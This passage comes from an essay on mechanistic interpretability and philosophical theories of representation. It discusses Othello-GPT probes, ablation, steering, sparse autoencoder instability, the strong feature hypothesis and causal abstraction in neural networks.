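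The network might have memorised sequences of moves. To check, the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on ordinary games, including some from the missing quarter. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though it does not show that the network keeps track of a board.

Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from the network's activations, but only with non-linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works if it instead classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

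The difference is easy to see in numbers. Let $t$ be $+1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's, and let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours". The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then:

$$\text{colour} = t \times m$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. If the network stores $t$ and $m$ separately, it can read each of them but cannot multiply them. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because of the labels the researchers chose, and their failure did not show that the network lacked a representation of the board.

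To find out whether the network used this information, Nanda and colleagues edited it. They added a vector to the activations at every layer so that one disc changed from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, while the record of moves stayed the same. The network's predictions changed to fit what the rules of Othello imply for the edited board. This is much better evidence of use than a successful probe, because an edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to have that effect.

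The experiment also shows how a state can misrepresent by Harding's standard. After the edit, the activations indicate that a disc is "mine" when the moves in the record make it "yours", and the network predicts moves for the wrong position. Reversing the edit would make the predictions fit the game again. A researcher could use the same method on the network's rare illegal moves, to test whether correcting the board encoded in the activations would have prevented them.

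Even Othello-GPT does not always depend on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that as a game progresses, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board state. Yetman's explanation is that near the end almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can do well without computing who owns which disc. A probe that found the board state at the last layer in such a position would have found information computed too late to affect the move.

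### Compensation and competing explanations

An ablation may have no effect even when the network normally relies on the ablated part. Suppose that the classifier described earlier also has a backup unit, which responds to horse-shaped outlines only when the horse unit is quiet. For Bess its activation is $b = \max(0, 8-a)$, and the network adds it to $a$ before calculating the probability:

| Bess's photograph | Horse unit | Backup unit | Probability of a horse |
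|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Horse unit ablated | 0 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the researcher ablates only the horse unit, she will conclude that it hardly matters, although it alone produced the output in the original run. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that something similar happens in language models. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, and how much they compensate varies with the input.

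Yetman discusses the related case of an event with two causes, each enough to produce it, such as a house that burns down because of a kitchen fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Yetman suggests removing each cause in turn, since researchers can run a network on the same input repeatedly. If the house burns down both times, each cause may have been enough on its own, or neither may have mattered and something else started the fire. The researcher therefore also needs to remove both together.

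In a mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, activity in a part of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both, it did not return before the mouse had to move. Each side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other, but researchers would not have learned this by silencing only one side.

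Ablation can also make a unit seem more important than it is. If researchers suddenly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing is disrupted at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other circuits that receive signals from the region. Ablating a unit can likewise give later layers a combination of activations they never normally receive, and so harm performance more than the loss of the unit's information alone would.

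Even a real and reliable effect may fit several accounts of what a part does. Suppose ablating the horse unit makes the answer "horse" less likely. The unit may detect horses, detect animals in general, or suppress the answer "cow" when it competes with "horse". Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the part supposedly performs and working out which other quantities should change. If the unit detects animals, ablating it should also make "dog" and "sheep" less likely. If it suppresses "cow", ablating it should make "cow" more likely and have little effect when the only alternatives are vehicles.

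This advice belongs to a set of principles that Hu and colleagues propose for moving from observations of a network to an account of how it works. They warn that every result depends on how the researcher measured it, and then recommend five things:

1. treating the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis,
2. separating information that a probe can read from information that the network uses,
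3. separating evidence that a part matters from evidence about what it does,
4. finding out how the parts depend on one another, and
5. checking what stays the same in other conditions or networks, and reconsidering the original choice in that light.

They call information "represented" if a probe can read it, whereas Harding treats this as only one of the conditions for representation. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, since both require an intervention to show that the network uses the information.

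### When causes and effects point to different properties

Intervening on a feature can also support a different interpretation than its activations do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the network's output towards the topic of war.

The steering result is irrelevant to a theory based only on causes. On Usher's or Eliasmith's theory, the feature represents whichever candidate has the right statistical relation to its activation, presumably something related to business. Fodor would also consider only what makes the feature activate. These theories can explain why a researcher should not label the feature "war", but they give her no reason to expect the effect of amplifying it.

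Freiesleben's definition is stricter. The feature activates for business, so it could represent business only if changing it also changed the role of business in the network's predictions. If amplifying it affects only talk of war, it represents neither business nor war. Ronge and colleagues, in their reading of the definition, explicitly require the same concept to appear in both the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs that change. A narrower concept might still meet both conditions. If the feature activates most strongly on text about tariffs and takeovers, and amplifying it makes "trade war" and "bidding war" more likely, it could represent commercial conflict.

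Requiring the causes and effects to match is too demanding for representations in general, though. A beaver's splash is about danger, even though its effect is to make other beavers dive. Similarly, a feature in a language model can represent one thing and cause the model to write about another. It is easy to mistake the meaning of the output for the content of the feature because the output consists of words, which have meanings of their own.

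Theories based on function can accept such a mismatch and use both kinds of evidence. On Dretske's 1988 theory, the feature represents business if training connected it to the output because it indicated business. The feature then causes the word "war" because of what it indicates, as with the young bird's peck. Neander would also favour business, or perhaps the vocabulary of business, since the earlier layers respond to that. On Millikan's theory, what the feature represents depends on when the later layers' response succeeds. Making "war" more likely reduces the loss when "war" is a likely continuation, so the feature represents something about the coming words.

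All three theories depend on what the feature did during training, when nobody was amplifying it. Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering vary with its strength, the layer and the context, so strong steering may produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. A more relevant experiment would ablate the feature while the network processes ordinary financial news. If "war" remained just as likely after "trade" and "bidding", and no other component was compensating, training could not have kept the feature for that effect. If "war" became less likely, the feature would normally have that effect, but Dretske and Millikan could still disagree about whether it represents business or the words to come.

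## Which part of the network carries the content

A causal theory can assign content to a state only after someone has picked out the state. The hypothetical horse unit discussed so far was a single neuron, chosen in advance. In a real network, a researcher must choose what to treat as a unit before asking what causes it to activate, and the same theory can assign different contents depending on her choice.

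Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about where networks keep information: in individual neurons, in directions and the flat subspaces they span, or in regions of any shape. Andrej Karpathy provided some evidence for the first in 2015, when he showed that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. But Hu and colleagues cite research in which a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the network's task. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own.

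### Three directions in a plane

Superposition explains how neurons can be the wrong unit. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record whether a photograph shows a horse, a boat or a piano. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$d_{\text{horse}} = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{boat}} = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{piano}} = (0,\ -1)$$

The activation vector is the sum of the directions for whatever is in the photograph. Later layers read a property by measuring how far this vector extends along the property's direction:

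| Photograph shows | Activation vector | Horse | Boat | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horse | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A boat | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A piano | (0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A horse and a boat | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers replace negative readings with zero, they recover a property perfectly when it occurs alone, at half strength when two occur together, and not at all when three do. Superposition therefore works well only when the properties seldom occur together. Layers with thousands of neurons have less of this interference because they have room for many directions that barely overlap.

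The second neuron has an activation of 0.5 for a horse and 0.5 for a boat. A causal theory will give this neuron the content "horse or boat" and the horse direction the content "horse". This disjunction differs from "horse or cow at night" because neither the neuron's response to a horse nor its response to a boat is plausibly a mistake. The disjunction arises only because the theory was applied to the neuron rather than to the horse direction.

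A researcher who sees only the activation vectors does not know which directions the layer uses. The vector (0, 1) could represent a horse and a boat together, or a fourth property with its own direction. An SAE's penalty on activations favours the fourth direction. Rebuilding the vector from the horse and boat directions takes two latents with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2, while a single "horse and boat" latent needs an activation of only 1.

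### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that the list of these features would have to be unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no feature made of smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity mainly on eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

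To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activation vectors better, the latent had added missing information. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent had duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. They found many latents of both kinds. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

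Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training another SAE on the dictionary of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each latent's direction from a few of its own 2,304 items. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

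The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The breakdown also doesn't show whether the network uses the parts separately. Still, the parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs, as we would expect if larger SAEs combine properties in single latents so that fewer latents need to be active. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares.

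The penalty can also stop a latent from responding to some examples of what it otherwise detects. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* describes an SAE with one latent for the name "Lily" and another for women's names. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by keeping the women's-names latent off whenever "Lily" appears. A causal theory would then have to say that this latent represents women's names other than Lily, although the language model itself need not treat Lily as an exception.

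### Different random seeds

Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers each SAE started from. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and could use 64 at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

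About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, and their automatic labels more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the rebuilt vectors and the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. SAEs with the standard penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they rebuilt the activation vectors less accurately.

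The directions of the unstable latents differed from one SAE to the next, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, using vectors of 32 numbers made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs divided up the plane in different ways.

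If the same thing happens in language models, the vehicle may sometimes be a whole subspace rather than a single direction within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way. Stability also does not show that a latent is a real unit of the network, because training favors merging properties in every SAE, and they could all merge the same ones.

### Latents in untrained networks

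In a 2025 paper, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, but the SAE latents still received plausible automatic labels. Gerasimov and colleagues, who cite this paper, found the same with a random GPT-2. The latents could score well on a standard test of labels, but few reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE.

The labels may well be true on an informational theory, because a random network still turns different words into different activation vectors. A latent can therefore respond to "horse" and carry information about whether that word is present. On a theory based on selected functions, the latent would represent nothing, like any other state of an untrained network. The experiments show that a good label is not evidence that training gave the network a feature for that property.

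### The strong feature hypothesis

Many examples support the modest claim that networks represent some properties with directions. A stronger claim is that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a complete catalogue of features would be a complete account of the network. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* cites Lewis Smith, who called the stronger claim the strong feature hypothesis and argued in 2024 that it could be wrong.

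One reason for doubt is that a program can contain variables that do not stand for anything in its input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a researcher who looked only at which inputs went with a count of seven would probably never work out that the variable was a counter. A network might have similar variables, and MaxAct would give them misleading labels or none.

A system can also know something without having a separate state that represents it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program that searches thousands of positions may choose a move because it leads to better positions on average. The program stores the choice somewhere but may have no state that represents the reason. Some knowledge has to be tacit. If a network could understand horses only by activating a horse feature, it would need something else to understand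 that feature, and so on without end.

Some networks also represent properties in ways other than one direction per property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's place in the sequence, so a researcher who looked only at directions would miss the places. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues know of no example in a pretrained large language model where such an encoding plays a causal role.

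A defender of the hypothesis can allow a feature to be a subspace or a curve as well as a direction. This fits the evidence better, but the more shapes a feature may take, the less the hypothesis rules out. A more modest defence is that a partial catalogue of features is still useful. Researchers can show that a network represents something by finding one feature for it, and they need a complete catalogue only to show that the network does *not* represent something.

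### Holism

On most causal theories, a single feature has content of its own, because a state represents horses through its connection to horses, whatever other states the system has. Holists doubt this because they think an item's meaning depends on its relations to other items. Language models seem to suit holism because they give words with similar meanings similar vectors.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no good account of similarity, since two words may be close in one model and far apart in another. Holists reply by comparing a word's neighbours instead of its position. "Horse" then has similar content in two models to the extent that the same words are nearest to it in both.

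SAEs suggest a rival view, on which a word's meaning is made of features. "King" might be *masculine* plus *royal* plus *leader*. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector by adding up the contributions of its latents, but *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* uses an analogy to argue that the rival view doesn't follow from this. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, you could rebuild many words by recombining strips from different sheets, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

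In the paper's example, four latents of a small SAE contributed noticeably for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One was for forms of "grow", and the others were for words ending in "-ing", first-person contexts and verbs about the body. The latent for "grow" supplies nearly all of the meaning, so the SAE has hardly broken the word down. The paper concludes that latents are further items in the network of similarities, alongside words, rather than the parts that make up meanings.

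This is a good argument against treating latents as a dictionary of basic meanings, but it is less of a problem for causal theories, which don't require features to be basic. A latent for "-ing" can represent that ending even if it isn't part of what "growing" means. Holism also has a difficulty, because similarities among items may not determine what any of them is about. For example, a ring of twelve vectors fits the months and the hours equally well. A whole vocabulary has a far more intricate pattern, so a rival match is harder to find, but the pattern still would not connect "horse" to horses.

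### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with a simple algorithm that the network might be using, then look for the parts of the network that play the roles of the algorithm's variables. On this approach, a part counts as a vehicle of content because of its place in the whole computation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm has three variables after the input:

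- $B_1$ is 1 if the objects in the left pair match, and 0 if not.
- $B_2$ is 1 if the objects in the right pair match, and 0 if not.
- $C$, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if $B_1 = B_2$, and 0 ("no") if not.

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers carry out interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had for a different input. Here $B_2$ takes its value from another run:

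| Run | Left pair | Right pair | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | circle, circle | star, square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | circle, star | square, square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, with $B_2$ from the other run | circle, circle | star, square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher then does the same to the network by patching the activations that she thinks play the role of $B_2$. If she is right, the network should now answer "yes", although it answered "no" both times without the intervention. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

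Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when every such test succeeds. If $L$ is the network, $H$ the algorithm and $i$ an intervention on the network, it requires that:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state with $\tau$ must give the same answer as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and running the algorithm under it.

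Geiger and colleagues built a small network that meets this condition. If the left pair of inputs is $x_1$ and $x_2$, two of its neurons compute:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The two neurons have the same value only when the inputs match, so together they play the role of $B_1$. Neither could do so alone. The first, for example, is 0 both when the inputs match and when $x_2$ is larger.

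Trained networks are harder to match to an algorithm. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons in a network that had learned this task. They succeeded after rotating the layer's activation space, which replaces the neurons with a new set of directions.

### What unrestricted maps allow

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be as simple as a rotation. Suppose a circuit computes whether the left pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no separate part that records whether the right pair matches. A map can derive the missing value from the other two, because the right pair matches exactly when the answer is "yes" and the left pair matches, or the answer is "no" and the left pair doesn't. With suitably complicated interventions, this circuit also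 counts as implementing the three-variable algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can group even scattered activations by the values the algorithm needs, then pick replacements that produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

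They also trained such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". On language models with random weights, the maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. These models could not do the task, so the maps must have done much of the computation. As the language models' training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that a map's complexity is informative.

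This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network uses, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from a perfect match. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Geiger and colleagues liken the result to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Newman's objection to Russell, which they do not mention, is at least as close a parallel. Newman showed that any collection with enough members has any structure you like if every set of pairs counts as a relation, and Sutter and colleagues showed something similar for maps. In both cases, the claim becomes informative once we restrict which relations or maps count.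 But Newman needed only the right number of objects, whereas the result about networks also requires activations that keep inputs apart and can produce the right outputs. More importantly, Russell's perceiver could not check which relation held among unperceived events because she had no access to them, but a researcher can examine every activation, fix a map in advance and test it on new inputs.

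### Limiting the maps

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between the two is very complicated, because a researcher could still use the map to control the network, at least in principle. They restrict the maps only when the aim is to explain what the network does, and especially to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training.

Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces. If she uses the three-variable algorithm, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. We can expect this only if arrows affect the same internal state that recorded whether the faces matched. A map that merely sorts the old activations into the right groups gives no reason to expect it. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for vehicles that are "native to how the system works". They cite research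 in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

One proposal is to let the kind of map vary with the network and task. Linear maps may suit some cases, while others may need curved or more complex maps. This is less precise than a general ban on non-linear maps, but it can be tested, because a map that only fits the original inputs should fail on new ones. Some choices would remain open, since two maps may predict new behaviour equally well.

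In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an algorithm. They alter parts of each network that don't matter for the task and compare the resulting activations. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, using a scale from 0 to 1, models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, and models from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies of how these models do the task. But the comparison counts activations as similar only if a linear map relates them, so the dilemma still applies.

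The choice of algorithm also affects whether a network can be wrong. If a network treats one pair of different objects as a match, the three-variable algorithm no longer fits it perfectly, but an algorithm that includes that pair as an exception does. Under the simpler algorithm, the network misrepresents the pair, while under the other it correctly represents the pair as "matching or on the list of exceptions". Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation may depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler or because the wider system treats the odd response as an error. The horse unit's response to cows at night raises the same choice, and causal abstraction does not determine which algorithm to prefer.
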